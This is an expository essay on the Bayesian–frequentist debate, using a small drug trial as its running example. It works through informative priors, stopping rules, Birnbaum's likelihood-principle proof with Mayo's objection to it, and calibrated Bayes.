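The FDA assumes that a company can justify borrowing information, but some critics reject all informative priors as equivalent to falsifying data. The critics' arithmetic is correct. A Beta(8,12) prior is equivalent to a flat prior plus 18 patients, 7 of them responders, so the posterior mode equals the maximum-likelihood estimate from those 18 patients and the 12 real ones combined. Secretly adding 18 invented patients to the trial's records would be fraud, and the critics ask why the same numbers should be acceptable in a prior.

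Fraud involves a false statement about what happened. An analyst who reports 3 responders among 12 patients, and separately reports a prior based on named earlier drugs, has said nothing false. Readers can check the earlier drugs. If they reject them as a basis for the prior, they can subtract 8 and 12 from the parameters of the Beta(11,21) posterior and recover the trial's 3 responders and 9 non-responders. They could not do this if the analyst had mixed invented records into the trial data.

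A flat prior, which the critics propose instead, can also add imaginary patients. If the prior is flat in the response rate, the posterior mode on the log-odds scale corresponds to a response rate of 4/14, as if someone had added one responder and one non-responder to the data. Which prior adds no imaginary patients therefore depends on the scale on which the mode is taken.

The objection holds if the 40% has no real basis, or if the analyst chose it after seeing a disappointing 25%. In those cases, the 18 patients are invented. Hiding the prior is also misleading, because the prior narrows the posterior. The standard deviation is 8.3 percentage points under Beta(8,12) and 11.7 under the flat prior, so readers who attribute the whole result to the trial will think it had more than twice as many patients as it did.

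Honest priors can also distort results when people combine studies. Suppose five teams each test the drug on 12 patients, see 3 responders, and use the same Beta(8,12) prior to estimate a 34% response rate. A reviewer who averages the five estimates also gets 34%, but has counted the data from earlier drugs five times. Counting those data once gives 23/80, or 29%. Each team should therefore publish its raw counts as well as its estimate.

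### Beliefs about thousands of parameters

A doctor can explain a belief about one response rate, but Ritov argues that nobody can hold honest beliefs about thousands of parameters at once. He distinguishes priors that represent beliefs from formal priors, which people choose because they lead to good estimates. He claims that in large models, belief-based priors fail in ways the people who chose them did not foresee, and the priors that work do not describe anyone's beliefs.

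Independent priors can leave each parameter quite uncertain while implying a narrow range for their average. Suppose a researcher studies 10,000 hospitals and gives each one's recovery rate an independent Beta(8,12) prior. The standard deviation is 10.7 points for each rate but a hundred times smaller for their average, so the researcher is 95% sure that the average lies between 39.8% and 40.2%. Putting a prior on the common mean allows more uncertainty about the overall average, but the researcher is still 95% sure that the average for any 5,000 hospitals chosen in advance is within about 0.4 points of the average for the rest. Few people who chose Beta(8,12) would want to bet that the two averages are so close.

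In Ritov's survey example, this kind of hidden certainty ruins an estimate. Researchers want to know how common a condition is among 100,000 people, each with their own probability of having it. Their only sample comes from a different survey, whose designers set each person's chance of an interview to save money, without knowing anything about the condition. Suppose half the people had a 2% chance of an interview and half had an 18% chance. The researchers know these chances and have no reason to connect them with the condition.

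The condition is slightly more common among people who were unlikely to be interviewed. It affects 32% of them and 28% of the others, and the true overall rate is 30%. A typical sample contains 1,000 people from the first group, of whom 320 have the condition, and 9,000 from the second, of whom 2,520 do.

A Bayesian who believes that the interview chances are unrelated to the condition does not use them, because they appear in the likelihood only as factors that do not depend on anyone's probability of having the condition, and so cancel from the posterior. The estimate is close to the sample average, 2,840/10,000, or 28.4%. Its standard error is about 0.5 points, so it is wrong by more than three standard errors. A larger survey would only make the Bayesian more confident of 28.4%.

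A frequentist can use a method that Horvitz and Thompson published in 1952, which weights each person interviewed by the inverse of their chance of an interview. The 320 people represent 320/0.02 = 16,000, and the 2,520 represent 2,520/0.18 = 14,000, for a total of 30% of the population. The standard error is larger, about 0.8 points, and the increase would bring no benefit if there were no connection. The frequentist accepts it to guard against a connection that nobody knew about.

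A Bayesian can reply that "I know of no connection" is a weaker belief than "there is no connection", and that the prior should have expressed the weaker one. In this example, if the researchers give the difference between the two groups a normal prior centred on zero with a standard deviation of 5 points, the estimate is 29.9%. This prior expresses an honest belief, and it nearly removes the bias.

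Ritov accepts that a Bayesian may assume a weak connection between the condition and the chance of an interview, but argues that this is not enough when that chance varies from person to person and is very small for some. To match the inverse weights in that case, the prior must make the condition depend strongly on the chance of an interview, which someone who thinks the two are unrelated does not believe. He concedes that such priors exist and work well, but says people find them by looking for a prior that reproduces a good frequentist estimate.

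His conclusion is too strong for models with a few groups, where people can state modest doubts and estimate the rest from the data. It is persuasive for models with thousands of parameters, because nobody has an opinion about every possible pattern among them. Assuming the parameters are independent looks modest but rules out most patterns. An analyst therefore needs some other reason to trust a prior there, such as simulations of how its estimates behave.

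### Using earlier evidence without a prior

Frequentists who refuse to put a prior on θ do not have to ignore earlier data. If an earlier trial gave the same drug to 18 similar patients and 7 responded, they can multiply the two likelihoods:

θ⁷(1 − θ)¹¹ × θ³(1 − θ)⁹ = θ¹⁰(1 − θ)²⁰.

The pooled likelihood peaks at 10/30, or 33.3%, which is also the posterior mode under a Beta(8,12) prior. Pooling requires no prior belief about θ, but it assumes that the two groups of patients have the same response rate. If the earlier data concern other drugs, the frequentist needs a model of how response rates vary between drugs, as in empirical Bayes.

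Earlier researchers often published only an estimate and a confidence interval, without the likelihood. Schweder and Hjort (2002), in *Frequentist Analogues of Priors and Posteriors*, recommend publishing a confidence distribution instead, a curve whose quantiles give the endpoints of the confidence intervals at every level. It looks like a posterior, but it describes how often the intervals would contain θ in repeated use and assigns no probability to θ.

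For a single waiting time t from an exponential distribution with unknown mean ψ, the confidence distribution is C(ψ) = exp(−t/ψ). If a patient relapses after 10 days, C is 5% at ψ = 3.3 days and 95% at ψ = 195 days, and these are the endpoints of the 90% confidence interval for the mean.

Multiplying confidence densities to combine confidence distributions can give the wrong estimate. The confidence density, which is the slope of the confidence distribution C, is proportional to ψ⁻² exp(−t/ψ), whereas the likelihood is ψ⁻¹ exp(−t/ψ). Suppose two patients both relapse after 10 days. The product of their likelihoods peaks at a mean of 10 days, which is the maximum-likelihood estimate, but the product of their confidence densities peaks at 5 days. Schweder and Hjort therefore convert each confidence distribution into a likelihood before multiplying. The same confidence distribution can come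 from different likelihoods, so the conversion depends on how the data arose, and they ask researchers to publish that information too.

With these tools, a frequentist can use most of the evidence behind a well-documented prior. But a doctor's hunch that the new drug will do about as well as the old ones has no sampling distribution, and so no likelihood to multiply. The Bayesian can put the hunch in the prior and show its effect, while the frequentist has to leave it out of the estimate and mention it beside the result.

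## Whether estimates should be judged by the data seen or by long-run performance

Suppose two hospitals each give the new drug to 12 patients, and 3 respond at each. One hospital planned a fixed-size trial of 12 patients. The other planned a stop-at-three trial, which would continue until a third patient responded, which happened with the twelfth. The patients' records could be identical. Should the hospitals report the same response rate?

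In the fixed-size trial, the probability of 3 responders is 220 θ³(1 − θ)⁹. The stop-at-three trial ends with patient 12 if that patient responds and exactly 2 of the first 11 did, which can happen in 55 orders, so the probability is 55 θ³(1 − θ)⁹. The first likelihood is four times the second at every θ, and a constant factor changes neither the maximum-likelihood estimate, which is 25% at both hospitals, nor the posterior under the Beta(8,12) prior. Some other methods give different answers for the two trials.

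| Method | Fixed-size trial | Stop-at-three trial |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum likelihood | 25.0% | 25.0% |
| Posterior mean, Beta(8,12) prior | 34.4% | 34.4% |
| Unbiased estimate | 25.0% | 18.2% |
| Posterior mean, Jeffreys's prior | 26.9% | 24.0% |
| P-value against a rate of 50% | 0.073 | 0.033 |

The unbiased estimate for the stop-at-three trial is 2/11. The last patient in such a trial always responds, so the estimate leaves that patient out and counts 2 responders among the other 11. Including that patient biases the plain proportion, 3 divided by the number of patients, upward. If the true response rate is 25%, the plain proportion averages 32% over repeated trials.

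Jeffreys's prior depends on the stopping rule because the Fisher information does. A stop-at-three trial needs 3/θ patients on average. Substituting 3/θ for n in the formula n/[θ(1 − θ)] gives 3/[θ²(1 − θ)], so the prior is proportional to 1/[θ√(1 − θ)]. The posterior is then Beta(3, 9.5), with mean 3/12.5.

The p-value is the chance, if the true rate were 50%, of a result at least as unfavourable as the one observed. For the fixed-size trial that means 3 or fewer responders, and for the stop-at-three trial it means needing 12 or more patients. *Calibrated Bayes* (Little, 2006) gives the same two p-values for a coin that lands heads 3 times in 12 tosses.

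So this dispute is not between maximum likelihood and Bayesian estimation. A statistician who uses maximum likelihood can ignore the hospital's plan, and so can a Bayesian who takes a prior from earlier drugs. The plan does matter to anyone who wants an unbiased estimate or uses Jeffreys's prior.

### The likelihood principle

The rule that the plan should not matter is a case of the likelihood principle. In *The Likelihood Principle*, Berger and Wolpert (1988) say roughly that the likelihood function contains all the evidence an experiment provides about θ. Two results with proportional likelihoods should therefore lead to the same conclusions about θ. They think that for many Bayesians this principle, more than any wish to use prior information, is the main difference between them and frequentists. Savage said he came to take Bayesian statistics seriously only through the likelihood principle.

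In 1962 the statistician Allan Birnbaum derived the likelihood principle from two other principles that many frequentists accept. One is sufficiency. If a summary of the data holds all their information about θ, two results with the same summary should lead to the same conclusions.

The other is conditionality, the principle that experiments nobody performed are irrelevant. Gandenberger, in *A New Proof of the Likelihood Principle*, illustrates it with a laboratory that has two precise thermometers and a poor one. John owns one of the precise thermometers, and you win the use of the other in a coin toss with a colleague. You and John measure identical samples and get identical readings. John's result is just statistically significant, but he says yours is not, because you might have had to use the poor thermometer. Most frequentists would side with you. Gandenberger adds that if John had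 won his own thermometer in a bet ten years ago, his reasoning would require him to take that bet into account.

Birnbaum's proof, applied to the drug, starts with an imaginary hospital that tosses a coin to choose its trial, running the fixed-size trial on heads and the stop-at-three trial on tails.

1. By conditionality, 3 responders among 12 after heads should lead to the same conclusions as the same result in a fixed-size trial with no coin. The same holds for tails and the stop-at-three trial.
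2. The two results have probabilities ½ × 220 θ³(1 − θ)⁹ and ½ × 55 θ³(1 − θ)⁹. Given that one of them happened, the chance that the coin landed heads is 4/5, whatever θ is. Knowing how it landed therefore adds no information about θ, and by sufficiency both results should lead to the same conclusions.
3. The fixed-size and stop-at-three trials should therefore lead to the same conclusions even if nobody tosses a coin.

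The proof applies to any two results with proportional likelihoods. If it is sound, a frequentist who accepts both premises has to give up p-values and confidence intervals as measures of evidence.

### Mayo's objection

The philosopher Deborah Mayo argues in *On the Birnbaum Argument for the Strong Likelihood Principle* (2014) that the proof is unsound because its steps require two incompatible analyses of the same data. If the analyst treats the coin toss as part of the experiment and ignores how it landed, both results have the average p-value, 0.053, which satisfies sufficiency. Conditionality instead requires 0.073 after heads and 0.033 after tails. The step from one trial to the other therefore works only if 0.073 equals 0.053 and 0.053 equals 0.033. Mayo concludes that a frequentist can hold both premises and still reject the likelihood principle. *67 Years of Cox's (1958) Chestnut*,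 a December 2025 post on Mayo's blog, repeats the charge that the choice is a "false dilemma".

Dawid (2014), in *Discussion of “On the Birnbaum Argument for the Strong Likelihood Principle”*, replied that Mayo's refutation fails because her version of conditionality differs from Birnbaum's. Peña and Berger (2017), in *A note on recent criticisms to Birnbaum’s theorem*, trace the problem to sufficiency instead. In their reading, Mayo applies sufficiency to the number a method produces for the combined experiment, whereas Birnbaum applied it to the analyst's final conclusion. An analyst who reports 0.073 after heads and 0.033 after tails violates Birnbaum's version of sufficiency by drawing different conclusions from two results that differ only in how a coin landed.

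Peña and Berger seem right that the conclusion follows from Birnbaum's definitions. But Mayo's argument still gives a frequentist who cares about error rates a reason to reject Birnbaum's strong form of sufficiency. The coin toss determines which trial took place and how often that trial gives misleading results, even though the way the coin landed carries no information about θ.

The statistician Michael Evans has a different worry, about linking the steps together. In his lectures, *Theory of Statistical Inference*, Evans (2026) compares these steps to pairs of numbers with a common factor greater than 1. 3 and 6 share such a factor, and so do 6 and 8, but 3 and 8 do not. A chain of acceptable links can therefore join unrelated things, and Evans holds that such an extension needs its own justification. Peña and Berger answer that Birnbaum's links are equalities. If one trial leads to the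 same conclusion as a second, and the second to the same conclusion as a third, all three conclusions are the same.

Other critics had tried to block the proof by restricting its premises, for example by limiting when an analyst may apply sufficiency after conditioning. Gandenberger's new proof avoids these restrictions by replacing sufficiency with another premise. Under this premise, if a one-stage experiment has the same probabilities, at every θ, as one that begins with a random choice between two smaller experiments, then matching results should count as equivalent evidence. Combined with conditionality, this again gives the likelihood principle. Gandenberger admits that the new premise is harder to grasp than sufficiency, and Mayo's objection, if it were correct, would apply to this proof too.

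### What the proof establishes

Birnbaum did not give up frequentist methods. He came to reject the likelihood principle because he saw no way to use likelihoods to control the probability of misleading interpretations. He later called the principle a "monster". The philosopher Ian Hacking, an early advocate of likelihood, also changed his mind, according to *The likelihood principle does not entail a ‘sure thing’* (2015).

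Gandenberger claims only that the proof refutes the view that frequentist methods measure evidence. To conclude that nobody should use these methods, we would also have to assume that a method should never give different outputs for equivalent evidence. Neyman and Pearson would have rejected that assumption, because they defended their methods as rules with good long-run results.

Peña and Berger themselves describe a case where a method should be judged by its long-run performance. A factory checks its production line repeatedly, using whichever of two gauges is free. Suppose that a fault shifts the reading by one standard deviation on the old gauge and by six on the new one, that each gauge is used for half the checks, and that the factory can tolerate false alarms in 5% of checks. If it allows 5% on each gauge, as conditionality suggests, it detects 63% of faults. If it allows 9.9% on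 the old gauge and 0.1% on the new one, it detects 69%, and false alarms still average 5%. The manager has no reason to care that checks on the old gauge are more prone to false alarms.

The likelihood principle also assumes the model is correct. Doctors who doubt that all patients had the same chance of responding can look at the order of the responses, even though the order does not affect the likelihood of θ. Helland and colleagues consider the principle less controversial within a fixed context, and note that different designs with the same likelihood can give different confidence intervals. They also cite Le Cam, who preferred not to follow the principle strictly.

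Even if the proof is sound, it gives the hospitals no reason to prefer 34% to 25%, because maximum likelihood obeys the likelihood principle as well as the Beta(8,12) prior does. The principle counts against Jeffreys's prior and Bernardo's reference priors, so it is awkward for Bayesians who want a standard prior for general use. Mayo quotes Berger's defence of such priors, that objectivity makes sense only relative to a frame of reference that includes the goal of the analysis.

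### When experimenters choose when to stop

The frequentist case is strongest when experimenters can keep collecting data until they like the result. Suppose researchers measure a drug's effect with errors of known standard deviation, and stop as soon as the average is 1.96 standard errors from zero. If the true effect is zero, a trial of any fixed size has a 5% chance of producing an average that far from zero, but researchers who keep collecting data are certain to get one eventually.

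Mayo considers a trial that stops after 169 measurements. They average 0.15σ, which is also the maximum-likelihood estimate, and under a flat prior the central 95% posterior interval just excludes zero. Anyone who follows the likelihood principle must treat this result as if the trial had been planned with that size. David Cox, the British statistician who introduced the two-instruments example, thought such a case was enough to refute the principle.

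A Bayesian can answer without mentioning the stopping rule. Suppose the prior gives a 50% probability to an effect of exactly zero and spreads the rest over a normal distribution with mean zero and variance σ². After those 169 measurements, the probability of a zero effect rises to 66%, and the posterior mean is only 0.05σ. In a large trial, an average 1.96 standard errors from zero is weak evidence of an effect, because most of the nonzero effects that the prior allows would have produced an average much further from zero.

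This prior also limits how often researchers can get misleading evidence by continuing to collect data. If the effect is zero, the chance that the data ever become 20 times as probable under the prior's non-zero effects as under zero is at most 1 in 20, because the ratio of these probabilities then averages 1 at every sample size.

A flat prior for the effect has no such limit, so the protection comes from the prior and not from Bayes' theorem alone. Little makes a related point about doctors who look at a trial's results before it ends. Looking early does not change the posterior, but it makes the posterior more sensitive to the prior, so the analyst has to justify the model more carefully. He notes that both schools cite such trials as a counterexample to the other's theory.

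In the stop-at-three trial, if the true rate is 25%, the plain proportion has a mean squared error of 0.035, and the unbiased rule that leaves out the last patient has 0.027. If the true rate is 75%, the proportion has the smaller error, 0.039 against 0.054. Because the error depends on the plan, a frequentist who reports 25% at both hospitals is using a rule with different long-run errors at each, and should tell readers so.

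The choice between Bayesian and frequentist methods may affect a trial's length more than its conclusion. *Bayesian inferences and frequentist evaluations* (2026), a blog post, quotes a study in which Martin Forster, Marco Novelli and Charlie Welch applied four frequentist and two Bayesian designs to data from DISC, a British trial whose recruitment was disrupted by the COVID-19 pandemic. All six designs gave the same result as the trial about which treatment was better, but they differed on restarting recruitment and so reached that result with different amounts of information. One trial cannot show whether such agreement is usual.

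### Results that never happened

Bayesians object that frequentist measures of accuracy depend on data that nobody saw. Berger and Wolpert give an example that can be adapted to blood pressure. Suppose that a monitor always reads 1 point too high or 1 point too low, with equal probability, and a nurse takes two readings. If the readings differ, their average is exactly right. If they agree, the nurse assumes that both are 1 point too high, and is right half the time. The readings differ in half of all cases, so the rule is right 75% of the time. But the nurse can see whether the readings differ, so it would be silly to report 75% when this particular answer is known to have either a 100% or a 50% chance of being right.

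Little's example is less artificial. Seven measurements have an average of 1 and a standard deviation of 1, so the usual 95% confidence interval is 1 ± 0.92. If the experimenter knows that the instrument's true standard deviation is 1.5, the interval widens to 1 ± 1.11. If the experimenter knows only that the true standard deviation is at least 1.5, the usual method still captures the true mean in 95% of repeated samples, but its interval here is narrower than the one for a standard deviation of exactly 1.5. A Bayesian analysis with a standard prior, restricted to standard deviations above 1.5, gives 1 ± 1.45. Little knows of no interval that has exactly 95% coverage and also makes proper use of the lower limit.

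A frequentist can answer the monitor example by counting only repetitions that resemble the present case: pairs of readings that agree if the observed pair agrees, or pairs that differ if it differs. This is good advice, but it brings back the reference class problem, and Peña and Berger know of no general rule for choosing the class. In another of Little's examples, 170 of 172 patients succeed on one treatment and 162 of 171 on another. Three standard frequentist tests give p-values of 0.016, 0.030 and 0.032, and much of the difference depends on whether the imagined repetitions keep the total number of failures at 11. A Bayesian avoids that choice but has to choose a prior.

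It can also be hard to find out what the plan was. If the doctors at the stop-at-three hospital never wrote theirs down, the choice between 25% and 18% depends on what they remember intending. Frequentist researchers can avoid this problem by publishing a trial's plan before it starts, but old records often come without one.

### How statisticians have settled the question for themselves

Lindley thought long-run performance had no place in judging estimates. *Bayesian Learning* (2021) summarises his argument, which starts from the premises that statistics studies uncertainty and that probability is the right measure of it. Statisticians already use probability for data given the parameters, so they should also use it for the parameters and draw every conclusion by its rules. Sosa and colleagues defended a similar view in 2025, starting from five axioms about rational preferences, though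 their argument, like others of this kind, does not determine which prior to use.

Efron (1986), in *Why Isn't Everyone a Bayesian?*, asked why so few statisticians had become Bayesians. Little reports that part of Efron's answer was that Fisher's theory of maximum likelihood is nearly automatic, while a Bayesian analysis "requires a great deal of thought about the given situation". Lindley replied in a comment that Bayes' theorem is automatic as well. According to *The Efron transition?* (2017), he also mocked an example about the product of two unknown parameters for being full of Greek letters, "as if this unusual alphabet was a repository of truth". Lindley had a serious point, because a statistician who knows what the letters stand for usually knows something about their values. But Efron had a point too, since automatic methods suit people who analyse many data sets with little time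 for each.

Looking back at Efron's article, Wasserman (2008) found frequentist thinking still dominant in statistics for the reasons Efron had given, though less so in machine learning. Efron later wrote, in a passage that McKinney (2015) quotes in *On Efron’s “Frequentist Accuracy of Bayesian Estimates”*, that he might like a Bayesian point estimate but not trust a "self-selected" prior to determine its accuracy. On this view, a hospital could report 34% and then calculate how much that estimate would vary over repeated trials.

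In Little's proposal, calibrated Bayes, the analyst uses Bayes' theorem to draw conclusions within a model and frequentist checks to decide whether the model is acceptable. Little credits the idea to George Box and Donald Rubin, among others. In Rubin's version, the analyst simulates new data from the fitted model and checks whether the real data look typical. For the seven measurements, the model with a standard deviation above 1.5 gives a sample variance as low as the observed one about 6.5% of the time, which Little considers low but not exceptional.

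The division addresses the main weakness of each school, but it does not fully satisfy the likelihood principle. The simulated data depend on the stopping rule, so the two hospitals could reach different verdicts on the same model. In *Philosophy and the Practice of Bayesian Statistics* (2013), Andrew Gelman and Cosma Shalizi accept this kind of checking because they treat the prior as one more assumption that the data can contradict, and reject the view of Bayesian statistics as a steady updating of belief.

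Bayarri and Berger measure long-run performance across the different real problems a statistician works on, so nobody has to imagine repeating the same trial. A Bayesian can accept that test without asking what other results might have occurred at one hospital.

Mayo's approach, called error statistics, requires more than good performance across many problems. According to *Dennis Lindley's "Philosophy of Statistics"* (2012), probability serves both to control a procedure's error rates and to measure how severely a test has probed a claim. One such claim is that the drug's response rate is below 50%. If the rate were 50%, the fixed-size trial would have produced more than 3 responders 93% of the time, and the stop-at-three trial would have ended before the twelfth patient 97% of the time. The claim has therefore passed a slightly more severe test at the stop-at-three hospital, although the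 likelihoods are proportional. A Bayesian would deny that this difference is evidence about the drug.

Several writers place the schools on a scale instead of choosing between them. The philosopher Hanti Lin distinguishes five positions on a spectrum from frequentist to Bayesian. Martin (2022), in *Valid and efficient imprecise-probabilistic inference with partial priors, I*, defines the two ends by the number of priors involved. A frequentist guarantee that holds at every θ also holds on average under every prior, while a Bayesian relies on a single prior. Analysts who can rule out some priors but cannot settle on one, including most doctors, fall in between. *A possibility-theoretic solution to Basu's Bayesian–frequentist via media* (2023) places almost everyone today near the frequentist end, including Bayesians, because people who develop new methods cannot ignore how those methods perform.

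In a March 2025 online exchange, *Debate between N. Matloff and F. Harrell on Bayesian vs. frequentist Analysis*, the statistician Norman Matloff accepted priors based on knowledge but not those based on feelings, because data can check a frequentist's assumptions but not feelings. The computer scientist Judea Pearl replied that all scientific knowledge rests on untestable assumptions. Matloff's distinction is weaker with only 12 patients, because such a small trial can expose a badly wrong prior more easily than it can reveal that patients differed in their chances of responding.
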